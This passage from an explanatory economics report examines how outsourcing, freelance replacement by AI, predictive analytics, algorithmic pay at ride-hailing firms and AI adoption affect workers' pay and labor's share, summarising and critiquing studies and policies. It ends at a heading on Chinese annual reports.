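Estefan and colleagues compared manufacturing plants that had outsourced before the ban with plants that had not. By 2024, the ban had raised total compensation at the first group by 16.4%. Salaries and benefits rose by 7.1%, and the plants also paid more in profit sharing and social security contributions. Labor's share rose by three percentage points. The researchers found no effect on employment, output, productivity or plant closures. Total labor costs did not rise either, because the plants stopped paying fees to staffing firms.

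Social security records show that the registered wages of workers who moved to direct employment were 10.4% higher by 2023. Some of that increase may be pay that staffing firms had previously hidden in vouchers. The 7.1% figure includes both salaries and benefits, so it better measures the raise in ordinary pay. But workers gain from a higher registered wage even when their total pay stays the same, because their pensions depend on it.

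It is unclear what funded the 16% increase, since staffing firms reported paying 98% of their value added to workers, which would leave far too little to cover it. Estefan and colleagues offer a model in which firms overstated their payrolls and inflated invoices to evade tax. In some of these arrangements, the staffing firm returned part of the client's payment in cash. If that was common, the 98% figure is too high, and much of the increase came from money that outsourcing had diverted from workers and the tax authorities.

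The ban shows that a government can stop this kind of outsourcing without reducing employment. It is weaker evidence about places where contractors make hiring easier. Estefan and colleagues cite research from Brazil, where legalizing the outsourcing of non-core jobs raised employment, and from India, where contract labor helped firms grow.

### A higher minimum wage in the French model

A minimum wage leaves firms free to outsource but sets a floor on what contractors can pay. In the 2022 version of their paper, Bilal and Lhuillier modeled a 5.5% increase in France's minimum wage alongside the growth in outsourcing from 1997 to 2016. They chose 5.5% because it was just enough to keep low-skill service workers' expected earnings from falling.

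| Change, 1997–2016 | Outsourcing alone | With a 5.5% higher minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Service workers' expected earnings | −1.5% | 0.0% |
| Service workers' average wage | −6.8% | −5.1% |
| Share of service workers without a job | −14.9 points | −13.8 points |
| Output | +6.1% | +6.5% |

Expected earnings depend on both wages and the chance of having a job. Even with the higher minimum wage, service workers' wages fall, but more of these workers have jobs than before outsourcing grew. Output rises slightly more because, in the model, unproductive employers hire too many people when labor is cheap, and a higher minimum wage discourages this.

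In the first version, Bilal and Lhuillier's estimates were less favorable: keeping labor's share from falling would take a 9% increase in the minimum wage and would reduce the output gains by a third. The 2025 version models the growth of outsourcing and a ban on it, but no minimum wage. Since the estimates of outsourcing's effects changed so much between versions, the 5.5% is best read as an illustration of how a wage floor could work.

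### Replacing freelancers with AI

A firm can also buy AI to do work that it used to buy from people. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) studies this using payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. The sample consists of firms that bought work through online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. But AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the AI spending cannot have replaced spending on freelancers.

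Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 with firms that had used them less. By the third quarter of 2025, freelance marketplaces' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more at the firms that had relied on freelancers most than at those that had relied on them least, while AI's share had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens reports that the most reliant firms spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every $1 they cut from freelance work. The figure for the next most reliant group was $0.30, and Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two.

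Even that wide range is uncertain. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and the paper's claim that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper implies $0.04–0.05. The comparison also leaves out any increase in AI spending common to all the firms, AI from Google and Microsoft, and any engineers a firm hires to run its systems. These omissions all make AI look cheaper than it is.

AI may not explain all of the drop in freelance spending. Stevens ranked firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter, so the top group must include some that happened to have a large project under way. Those firms' spending would have fallen later even without AI. Stevens acknowledges one related warning sign, that the most exposed firms' freelance spending was already unusually high in late 2021, before the comparison period.

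Earlier research cited by Stevens found that demand for freelance skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while demand for skills such as building chatbots held steady or grew. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed-price budgets on Upwork were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects in the same line of work and month. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in good news about freelancing. Even with larger budgets per project, the number of projects and total spending could have fallen.

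Buying AI affects labor's share differently from hiring a contractor. A cleaning contractor spends most of its fee on wages, which replace most of the wages the client stopped paying. An AI provider employs some people, but it needs very few extra staff to serve another customer, and much of its revenue pays for chips, electricity and buildings.

Suppose the firm in the earlier example replaces its contractor, which charged 5.4, with an AI service that costs $0.30 for every dollar the contractor charged. The firm now pays 1.62. Its payroll is still 33, but its value added rises to 58.4, so its labor share falls from 60.4% to 56.5%. The 5.2 that the contractor paid in wages is gone. Even if the AI provider spent its whole fee on wages, total pay would be only 34.6 out of 60, or 57.7%, compared with 63.7% under the contractor. If the AI service cost $0.03 on the dollar, the share would be at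 most 55.3%.

The effect on the national labor share also depends on what the displaced workers do next. Suppose they all find jobs at their old pay in firms with a labor share of 65%. They would earn 5.2 and add 8 to the value added of their new employers. Total pay would be at least as high as before the switch to AI, but value added would rise from 60 to 68. Labor's share would fall by at least five points, to between 56.2% and 58.6%, even though no worker had lost income.

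## Analytics: using data to run the firm and to set pay

Outsourcing and bought-in AI replace some of a firm's employees, while analytics mostly leaves the work with them and changes what managers know about it. Managers can use data to raise value added, for example by predicting when a machine will break down or how many customers will come in on Saturday. They can also use it to predict the lowest pay a worker would accept without quitting, which mainly changes how value added is divided between the firm and its workers.

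### Predictive analytics in American factories

Predictive analytics means using past and current data to forecast things such as next month's orders. Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) studied it in *The Power of Prediction* by adding questions to a compulsory Census Bureau survey of manufacturers. About 30,000 plants reported how often they relied on statistical forecasts in 2015 and, from memory, in 2010. Nearly three quarters already used them in 2010, but typically only once a year or once a month. Very little of this was AI, since machine learning was still rare in American manufacturing in 2018.

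Plants that used predictive analytics sold 2.9% more than plants in the same narrow industry with the same number of employees and the same spending on machinery and materials. After also adjusting for computer equipment, workers' education and management practices, the difference was 1.5%, with a 95% range from 0.5% to 2.4%. For a typical plant with sales of $32 million, those estimates come to $918,000 and $464,000 a year.

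Plants that use forecasts may be more productive simply because they are better run. Few plants changed their forecasting habits, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not learn much from those changes and used the influence of government rules instead. A quarter of the plants said that such rules partly determined what data they collected, for instance on emissions. Those plants used predictive analytics more often, presumably because they already had the sensors and trained staff. By this method, one step up in frequency, such as from yearly to monthly, raised productivity by 5.1%, compared with 0.9% in the ordinary comparison.

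A gap that large calls for caution. The researchers suggest that errors in the survey answers make the ordinary estimate too low, and that plants prompted by regulators had more to gain. But closely regulated plants may also differ from their neighbors in other ways that raise sales. The timing of the gains is more reassuring. Plants that started using forecasts between 2010 and 2015 performed no better than non-users until 2013, were ahead of them by 2014, and had caught up with the early users by 2016.

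The gains were concentrated in certain kinds of plants:

| Feature of the plant | Gain with the feature (95% range) | Gain without it (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth for computer equipment | 4.1% (0.5 to 7.6) | 0.8% (−0.2 to 1.7) |
| Top quarter for workers with degrees | 2.9% (0.8 to 4.9) | 0.5% (−0.5 to 1.6) |
| Production designed for a steady flow | 3.1% (1.5 to 4.7) | 0.1% (−1.0 to 1.2) |

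The contrast is clearest for plants with a steady flow, such as those that make one product continuously instead of many in small batches. Their machines produce plenty of comparable data, and their conditions change slowly enough for past patterns to continue. For computer equipment, the difference between the two groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### What the factory results imply for workers

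Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not estimate effects on pay or headcount. Their calculation holds the number of employees fixed, so it cannot show whether plants hired or laid off people after they adopted predictive analytics. Value added was 2.2% higher at plants that used predictive analytics than at similar plants with the same number of employees. If none of that gain went to workers, a labor share of 60% would fall to 58.7%. If pay rose by a tenth of that percentage, or about 0.2%, in line with earlier estimates of pass-through, the share would fall to 58.8%.

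Some of the measured productivity gain may come from higher prices rather than extra output. The researchers counted sales in dollars, and a firm that forecasts demand well can also set its prices better. Higher prices would raise the markup too, and a higher markup lowers labor's share.

Analytics could also lower the national labor share by helping plants with low labor shares win customers from other plants. Plants with a steady flow of production tend to rely heavily on machinery, and the census study *Data in Action* found that large plants belonging to firms with several sites were the first to base decisions on data. Such plants may have low labor shares to begin with, but neither study tested whether analytics lowers the national share in this way.

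The closest thing to a direct estimate of how data affects labor's share comes from finance, where investment firms combine data with analysts' work to decide what to buy. Abis and Veldkamp (2024), in *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production*, used hiring and wage records to infer how much data these firms held and how much it contributed to their output. They predict that big-data technologies will lower labor's share in the industry by 5% and that the owners of the data will get the difference. This is a long-run prediction from a model, and it depends on inferred data holdings because firms do not report how much data they have.

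### Fewer plant managers and more temporary workers

*Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023) used the same census survey to study more than 25,000 plants. It found that plants using more predictive analytics left fewer decisions to local managers, spent less on managers' pay, and tied bonuses, promotions and firings more closely to measured performance.

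Firms used to give plant managers authority and higher pay partly because they knew things about the plant that headquarters did not. Once the data go straight to headquarters, executives there can decide on hiring, pay and prices themselves, which explains the loss of managers' jobs. Decision support can therefore reduce the rents of the managers it is supposed to advise.

The number of ordinary workers stayed roughly the same, according to the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, a summary from Labro's university. But plants used more part-time and temporary workers, and more people trained for several jobs whom they could call in at irregular hours. Labro calls this the "uberization" of manufacturing. The finding also appears in the summary of an early draft, *Predictive Analytics And the Changing Manufacturing Employment Relationship*,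 but not in the summary of the published article, which concentrates on managers.

Belgian firms that hired consultants changed in the opposite way, adding slightly more managers and using fewer hours from temp agencies. One difference is that a consultant's report helps the managers who receive it, while live plant data lets headquarters operate with fewer managers.

If the temporary workers came from agencies, the plant's labor share would fall even if they earned the same, as with any outsourcing. The results are also associations between two survey years, although the draft's results held up when the researchers used government demand for data in the same way as Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

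### Scheduling hours

Shop and restaurant workers' weekly income depends on their hours as much as on their hourly wage. Scheduling software forecasts how busy a shop will be and assigns shifts to match. It is common even in small businesses. One supplier, Homebase, provides scheduling and other personnel tools to over 100,000 small businesses, according to *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability*.

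Whether such software cuts hours depends on what it counts. Labor costs are easy to see, but sales lost because nobody was free to help a customer are not. Suppose another hour of staff time costs $20 and brings in $80 of sales, of which $32 is left after paying for the goods. Software that only minimizes labor cost would cut the hour, while software that estimates the lost sales would keep it. *Setting Retail Staffing Levels* describes a method that uses a store's past revenue and staffing to estimate how much more it would sell with more people on the floor. In a Knowledge at Wharton article, the researchers argue that having enough well-trained staff is the long-term way to keep margins stable.

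The best experiment on schedules, reported in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, tested fairer practices rather than software. It took place at 28 stores of the clothing chain Gap in and around San Francisco and Chicago. Over nine months, stores that made schedules more consistent and predictable, and gave employees more control over them, sold 3.3% more while using 1.8% less labor. Sales per unit of labor rose 5.1%.

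Workers got better schedules, but apparently not more money. If hourly pay stayed the same, payroll fell by 1.8% and its share of sales fell by almost 5%. That would count as a loss for labor, even though many employees may have preferred the new schedules. Labor's share doesn't include the value of steady shifts to, for example, a parent who has to book childcare.

A store's totals can also stay constant while some workers lose hours they need. *Evidence of the Unintended Labor Scheduling Implications of the Minimum Wage* compared stores in California, where the minimum wage rose every year after 2015, with stores in Texas, where it did not. Total hours barely changed, but California stores divided them differently among their workers.

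Some cities limit how employers schedule. New York requires fast-food chains to announce schedules in advance, pay extra for late changes and offer open hours to existing staff before hiring. Pickens and Sojourner (2025) found no effect on employment. None of these studies measures how workers' earnings changed when an employer adopted scheduling software, which is the result that matters most here.

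### Why employers can pay less than workers add

The bargaining formula explains pay by how a firm shares its rents. An employer can also underpay workers without any bargaining if few of them would leave over a small difference in pay. The markdown is the gap between what a worker adds to the firm's revenue and what they earn.

Suppose a warehouse employs 100 people at $20 an hour and has to raise its wage by 0.25% to attract 1% more workers. To hire one more person, it has to pay everyone $20.05. The new worker costs $20.05 and the raises for the other 100 cost $5, so the hire costs about $25 an hour in total. The warehouse stops hiring when another worker would add less than that. Its workers earn $20 an hour although the last one hired adds about $25, a markdown of 20%.

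The general rule is:

wage = revenue added by the last worker × e ÷ (1 + e)

Here e is the percentage by which the workforce grows when the firm raises its wage by 1%. In the warehouse e is 4, so the wage is four fifths of what the last worker adds. If workers were more willing to change jobs and e were 9, the wage would be nine tenths of what the last worker adds.

Analytics can change this calculation in two ways. An employer may learn that its workers are less likely to leave than it had thought, and lower the wage it offers everyone. Or it may use software to estimate the lowest wage each person would accept, and pay people differently for the same job. Individual wages give the firm a reason to pay some people less, but also a reason to hire more workers, because it no longer has to raise everyone's pay to hire one more.

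### Two workers with one wage or two

Suppose Ana would work for $15 an hour and Ben for $20, and each would add $30 an hour to a firm's value added. If the firm pays everyone the same wage, it can hire Ana alone at $15 and keep $15, or hire both at $20 and keep $20, so it hires both. If it then uses software to learn what each would accept, it pays Ana $15 and Ben $20 and keeps $25.

Now suppose each adds only $24. With a single wage, the firm keeps $9 if it hires only Ana and $8 if it hires both, so it does not hire Ben. With personal wages, it hires both and keeps $13.

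| Each worker adds | Wages | Hired | Total pay | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $20 for everyone | Ana and Ben | $40 | 66.7% |
| $30 | Personal | Ana and Ben | $35 | 58.3% |
| $24 | $15 for everyone | Ana | $15 | 62.5% |
| $24 | Personal | Ana and Ben | $35 | 72.9% |

The effect of personal wages on the firm's labor share changes direction when each worker adds $25. If each adds more than that, the firm would have hired both anyway, and personal wages only cut Ana's pay by $5. If each adds between $20 and $25, personal wages lead the firm to hire Ben too, and its labor share rises. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether personal wages raise or lower the labor share.

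The good case helps workers less than it looks. Ben's $20 is, by assumption, just enough to make him take the job over his best alternative, so he is hardly better off than before and the firm gets nearly all the benefit. The national labor share could also still fall if Ben already had a job. Suppose he had been earning $20 at another firm, where he added $22. Before the move, the two workers together earned $35 out of $46, or 76.1%. Afterward they earn $35 out of $48, or 72.9%.

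The risk of misjudging what a worker will accept limits how far an employer can lower pay. If Ana adds $30 and earns $15, offering her $14 saves the firm $1 if she accepts and loses it $15 if she leaves. The lower offer raises expected profit only if the firm is more than 94% sure that she will accept. Workers' resentment also limits pay cuts, and it was one reason large employers outsourced jobs instead of cutting the pay for them. Algorithmic pay, which software sets or adjusts using data on individual workers, may weaken that limit if workers cannot see what others get.

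### Drivers for Uber and Lyft

Ride-hailing companies were among the first to use algorithmic pay. Veena Dubal, a law professor, described drivers' experience of it in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), based on years of fieldwork. Drivers told her that they earned different amounts from one another for largely the same work and could not work out why. Some blamed themselves or assumed that others had found a trick.

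In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages through ‘surveillance pay’*, Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón describe a Lyft driver named Nicole. She worked in health care during the week and drove on Saturdays until she had made $200 toward her mortgage. Within two months she was earning up to $50 less for her usual shift, and over the next year her earnings per shift fell by another $50, so she started driving on Sundays too. Lyft may have lowered her pay because it predicted that she would keep driving, but she could not have distinguished this from the effect of more drivers, fewer passengers or a lower rate for everyone.

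Most of the figures on drivers' earnings don't show whether companies use personal data to set pay. A worker-led study put the pay of Uber and Lyft drivers in California at $6.20 an hour, far below the state's minimum wage, but a company can pay everyone badly without using personal data. Dubal and Negrón also mention industry research showing that people who drive longer hours earn less per hour. This could happen even if all drivers were paid at the same rate, because someone who drives only on Saturday night works the busiest hours, while someone who drives all week also works quiet ones.

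In a more direct test, Uber drivers compared what the app offered them and found different pay for the same work. The test involved only a handful of drivers and could not show whether their personal histories caused the differences.

The largest study attributes the gender pay gap to causes other than personal pay. Cook and colleagues (2021), who included Uber's chief economist, analyzed records of over a million drivers and found that women earned about 7% less per hour than men, although neither the pay formula nor the assignment of trips took gender into account. They attributed the gap to differences in experience with the app, where people drove and how fast they drove. Dubal objects that a company should not treat such a gap as acceptable just because nobody programmed it. The data also come from a period when Uber paid by a fixed formula for time and distance, so they provide little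 evidence about what happened after it dropped that formula.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) examines the later system in Britain. Binns and colleagues worked with drivers and union organizers to analyze 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing. Afterward, drivers earned less and waited longer for jobs, pay became less predictable and more unequal, and Uber kept a larger share of the fare. The drivers were not a random sample, and there was no comparison group. An influx of new drivers could explain the longer waits. It less easily explains Uber's larger share, unless Uber used the plentiful supply of drivers to pay them less, as an employer with a markdown would.

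A fall in drivers' pay would barely lower the official US labor share, because most drivers are self-employed and the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates their earnings from employees' pay. If Uber keeps a dollar that used to go to a driver, the bureau's estimate of labor income stays the same.

### Software for other employers

To see whether algorithmic pay was spreading beyond driving and delivery, Dubal and Negrón screened 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers. They judged 20 of them highly likely to enable algorithmic pay. Five of the 20 make products for customer service, four for health care, one for delivery and one for manufacturing, and the other nine sell to many industries. Sixteen of the 20 link their products directly to payroll or personnel systems.

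Some software sets the structure of pay, such as bonus tiers and wage bands, while other software calculates an individual's pay from day to day. Wage bands are less likely than daily calculations to make a worker's income fluctuate, but they can hold down pay for a whole workforce. Most of the products reviewed did not show workers the data or reasoning behind their pay, and only a few let workers contest a decision. Many applied the same performance targets to quite different jobs.

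The audit shows what the products can do but not how they affected anyone's pay. Some of its classifications are also guesses about how customers use the products. For example, AssemblyAI, known mainly for speech recognition, is one of several listed vendors whose customers the researchers "suspect" of using the products to make decisions about pay. The researchers name Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive among the employers that use the audited tools, but a company can buy software to score customer calls and still let its managers set pay. The figure of 20 out of 500 also doesn't measure how common the practice is, since one vendor may have thousands of customers and another none.

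Linking analytics software to payroll could even raise pay. If the software detects good work that a supervisor overlooked, the worker may get a bonus. The tighter link between performance and bonuses in American factories might have helped some workers this way, but Labro and colleagues do not report whether it did. To find out, researchers would need payroll records from before and after employers started using the software.

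### Laws on algorithmic pay

American federal law does not generally forbid employers to pay one person less than another because software predicts that she will accept less. It does set a minimum wage, and it forbids employers to pay people less because of their race, sex, religion, age or disability, or to punish employees for organizing a union.

Drivers often aren't guaranteed even the minimum wage. In 2020 California voters approved a ballot measure, sponsored by Uber, Lyft and two delivery companies, that exempted app-based drivers from the state's wage and hour rules. The measure instead guarantees them 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for time spent on a job. At the 2025 minimum of $16.50 an hour, the guarantee is $19.80. A driver who spends 20 minutes of every hour waiting for a job is guaranteed $13.20 for that hour. A company can therefore lower hourly earnings without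 changing the price of a trip, by letting more drivers wait.

Dubal and Negrón want legislatures to ban the use of real-time data to automate either pay structures or individual pay. A narrower ban would cover only individual pay. Dubal and Negrón do not think making companies disclose how their systems work is enough. European workers who used data-protection law to get explanations of these systems said the systems changed too often for the explanations to help them predict their income.

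Governments have so far relied largely on disclosure and human review. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that affect their pay and assignments, and to have a person make any decision to close a worker's account. It does not ban algorithmic pay, and it covers platforms such as Uber, not a hospital that buys similar software. Works councils in some countries have separate rights over such purchases. California privacy rules approved in September 2025 require larger businesses, starting January 1, 2027, to give notice when they let automated systems replace human decisions about pay, and to explain those decisions on request.

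Stronger proposals failed in 2025. California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. A Colorado bill, HB25-1264, which would have banned using surveillance data to set individual wages, also failed.

In the example of Ana and Ben, a ban on personal wages restores Ana's $5 when each worker adds $30, but Ben loses his job under the ban when each adds $24. A minimum wage of $20 works better in both cases. The firm can no longer save money by hiring only Ana at $15, so it hires both at $20, and labor's share is 66.7% in the first case and 83.3% in the second. But the legislature would have to set the minimum carefully, because the less productive firm would hire nobody if it were above $24.

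## Pay, headcount and labor's share in firms that adopted AI

Very little of the predictive analytics in American factories was AI. Many more firms began using AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 economists could study them using surveys, company accounts and payment records. Most of these studies find somewhat higher productivity and little change in headcount, but their results on pay differ.

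The share of firms that count as AI users depends heavily on the survey question. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a nationally representative Census Bureau survey and found that 18% of American firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. A firm where a few people draft emails with a chatbot might answer yes to one survey and no to the other.

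### Productivity and headcount

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised labor productivity in Europe by 4%. Employment did not fall, and workers at firms with AI earned more. The data cover about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States.

Firms that use AI tend to be larger and may be better run, so simply comparing them with other firms would overstate AI's effect on productivity. The researchers instead assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms and tested whether productivity was higher where that rate was higher. Suppose 40% of American firms similar to a Dutch machine maker use AI, but only 20% of those similar to a Spanish one. If Dutch firms of this kind are more productive, the researchers attribute the difference to AI, because nothing that happened in the Netherlands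 could have changed how many American firms adopted it.

The weak point is the matching of firms to counterparts, which relied partly on innovation, investment and management practices. These can all raise productivity without AI, so a well-managed European firm would be assigned a high adoption rate and be more productive anyway. The survey question also covered big data analytics, not just AI.

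*AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment and software. By Autor and Kausik's estimates, that alone would not lower labor's share, because firms cannot substitute capital for labor easily enough. But medium and large firms gained the most, and large firms often have low labor shares. If large firms also win customers from smaller ones, the national share falls because more business goes to firms where labor's share is low.

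American finance executives report smaller gains. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 of them between November 2025 and January 2026 and asked how much of the change at their firms was due to AI. The executives said AI raised labor productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025. Their answers about revenue and employment imply a much smaller gain, about 0.8% in high-skill services such as finance and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

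Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will come later. The lower figures are the relevant ones for labor's share, because saving an hour of work doesn't change the share if it neither brings in revenue nor reduces pay.

Capital deepening explained little of the productivity gain at American firms. The rest may come from better methods and new products, but Baslandze and colleagues note that it could also include higher markups, which would lower labor's share. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with large companies cutting jobs and small ones adding a few.

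In the four-country survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. If pay per worker did not change, a labor share of 60% would fall to 59.2%. Employees at the same kinds of firms expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

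### Firms that spent the most on AI

Payment records show when a firm started buying AI and how much it spent, details that executives may not remember well. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked payments made through Ramp, an expense-management company, to employment histories from online professional profiles. The data cover 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. Two of the researchers work for Ramp and the third for Revelio Labs, which compiles the profiles.

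One study counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Among the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee in those months, headcount was 10.2% higher over the next two years than at comparable firms that had not yet adopted AI. The other two thirds showed no detectable change in headcount.

Firms that buy a lot of AI may be about to grow anyway. A startup that has just raised money will hire people and buy software in the same month. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that adopters were already larger, more technical and growing faster, so they compared heavy spenders with firms that became heavy spenders later. Those firms are a better comparison group than firms that never bought AI. But if firms tend to adopt AI at the start of a growth spurt, the study is still comparing firms in the middle of a growth spurt with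 firms whose spurt hasn't started.

The ranking may make this worse because it divides AI spending after adoption by the number of employees before adoption. For example, two firms might each have 20 employees and pay $30 a month per person for AI. If one hires five more people right away, it spends $750 a month and scores $37.50 per original employee. The other stays at 20 and scores $30. The first firm ranks higher because it hired, although both use AI equally intensively.

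Headcount grew in sales, customer service and administration as well as engineering, but much of the growth came from the information sector. Headcount also leaves out freelancers, and some of Ramp's customers bought less freelance work as they spent more on AI. The study is good evidence that buying AI does not usually lead to mass layoffs within two years, but weaker evidence that AI creates jobs. It does not estimate pay or labor's share.

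*Too fast to adjust* (2026) cites French research by Aghion and colleagues that also found higher average employment at firms that adopted AI, with effects that depended on how the firms used it.

### Entry-level jobs

Heavy spenders on AI in Ramp's data also had 12% more entry-level staff, which is surprising because other studies find that AI hurts beginners. Kharazian and colleagues cite an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson's group, based on payroll records, that employment fell about 16% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

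*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) looks at firms that adopted AI coding tools. These firms hired fewer beginners for coding-heavy jobs. They hired as many experienced people as before but wanted them to have more education and experience. The firms adjusted through hiring rather than departures.

The results may differ because the studies cover different kinds of firms. Ramp's customers are disproportionately in technology and knowledge work, and a growing startup can hire junior staff while a large employer closes its graduate program. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* also warns that adopters may take business from other firms, so neither result shows what happens to the total number of entry-level jobs.

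Hiring fewer beginners also raises a firm's average pay without giving anyone a raise. Such a shift in hiring could account for some of the higher pay at European firms with AI.

### Conflicting results on pay

The most pessimistic findings on pay come from the United States. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, used job histories of 138 million workers. They ranked firms by how much of their employees' work, as of October 2022, a language model could do or greatly speed up, then compared the least exposed fifth with the rest.

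After ChatGPT's release, inflation-adjusted starting pay at the more exposed firms fell by 4.5% relative to the least exposed firms. It fell by 6.3% in junior jobs and 5.9% in mid-level jobs, while senior pay held steady or rose. The paper's abstract describes the 4.5% as a fall in the firms' average wage, but the estimate covers only new positions. If a fifth of a firm's workers were new, a 4.5% drop in their starting pay would reduce the firm's average pay by 0.9%.

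Several checks support the result. Starting pay in the two groups of firms had followed similar paths before 2022. The fall was larger at more exposed firms, reaching 7.7% in the most exposed fifth, and official wage records show the same pattern. The researchers also weighted the firms so that the two groups had a similar mix of industries.

The study measures firms' exposure to AI, which doesn't show that they adopted it. It treats four fifths of firms as exposed, and pay at those firms diverged almost immediately, yet three years later only 18% of American firms used AI in a business function. In 2022, interest rates were also rising and the technology industry's hiring boom was ending, which hurt many of the office jobs exposed to AI. Balancing the industries only partly corrects for this, since exposed jobs may have suffered more than others within each industry.

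The pay data are also incomplete. They come from job advertisements, work-visa paperwork and salaries that workers reported themselves, and a statistical model filled in the rest. Exposed firms began hiring people with less education for junior and mid-level jobs, so some of the fall in starting pay may come from hiring different people rather than paying the same people less.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records to study workers' use of AI chatbots and found hardly any effect on wages or hours. They ruled out effects of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release, according to *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025). The review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at 1%.

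These limits rule out a large gain or loss for the average worker, but they reveal little about how workers and owners split the benefits. If pay rises by a tenth as much as productivity, even a 4% productivity gain would raise pay by only 0.4%. The Danish results may be consistent with the American ones, because a cut in starting pay takes years to show up in the average pay of all workers.

### What employers plan to do with the gains

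Between November 2024 and April 2025, Brüll and colleagues surveyed German tax advisers about their plans as employers. They also asked what share of the core work in four occupations could be automated. They then showed a randomly chosen group the expert estimates: 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. The control group saw only its own guesses. Such random assignment is unusual in this literature. Most respondents had guessed much lower than the experts.

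Employers who saw the estimates raised their forecasts of revenue and profit but hardly changed their plans for wages, even though tax clerks had been scarce for years, which should have made raises more likely. They planned more training but no more hiring or dismissals, and their later job advertisements did not change either. German law largely fixes what tax advisers charge, so Brüll and colleagues infer that the extra revenue would come from clerks serving more clients.

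If these forecasts came true, revenue per worker would rise, pay would not keep up, and labor's share would fall. But these are plans in one regulated profession, and employers who do not expect to give raises may have to if rivals try to hire their clerks. The expert estimates also cover ordinary accounting software, not only newer AI, so the experiment is about automation in general.

### Labor's share at Italian firms

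*The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026), a Bank of Italy study, comes closest to measuring what AI does to labor's share. It compares firms with at least 50 employees that said in 2024 that they were using AI, about 11% of those surveyed, with firms that called AI unimportant for their business. The study treats 2016 to 2022 as "before" and 2023 to 2024 as "after", but its data on employment by type of worker end in 2023. The 95% ranges below come from the paper's standard errors.

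| Outcome | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per employee | +4.3% | +1.4 to +7.2 |
| Labor cost per employee | −1.3% | −3.1 to +0.5 |
| Labor's share of value added | −3.6% | −8.1 to +0.9 |
| Employment | +0.4% | −1.0 to +1.8 |
| White-collar employment | +2.3% | +0.9 to +3.7 |
| Blue-collar employment | −7.7% | −10.4 to −5.0 |

A 3.6% fall in labor's share would take a firm from 60% to about 57.9%, but the estimate's range includes zero, so there may have been no fall. The paper's text gives a productivity gain of 5.2%, which is larger than the figure in its table.

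The three estimates at the top of the table do not fully agree. If value added per employee rose by 4.3% and labor cost per employee fell by 1.3%, labor's share should have fallen by about 5.6%, but the estimated fall is 3.6%. Ropele and Tagliabracci capped extreme values, and doing this separately for each variable may explain the gap. The larger fall would take the share from 60% to 56.7%. Either way, the estimates give no sign that workers received any of the gain.

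The study has some serious weaknesses. Judging by the notes to its tables, the researchers held sales, assets and headcount constant. If a firm's sales stay the same, its value added can rise only if it buys less from other firms, so the 4.3% leaves out any gain from selling more, which is what many firms want from AI. The employment estimate is even harder to interpret. Unless the researchers used an earlier year's headcount, they held headcount constant while testing whether it had changed.

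The survey question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so some of these firms may have had robots and no language models. That might help explain the loss of blue-collar jobs, although blue-collar workers' share of employment was already changing differently at the two groups of firms before 2023. It is generally hard to tell AI apart from other technology. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that across American sectors, the share of firms using AI has a correlation of 0.92 with cloud use and 0.90 with specialized software, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

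The true uncertainty is probably wider than the table suggests, because the method behind the standard errors works best over long periods and the data cover only nine years.

### Counting AI words in Chinese annual reports

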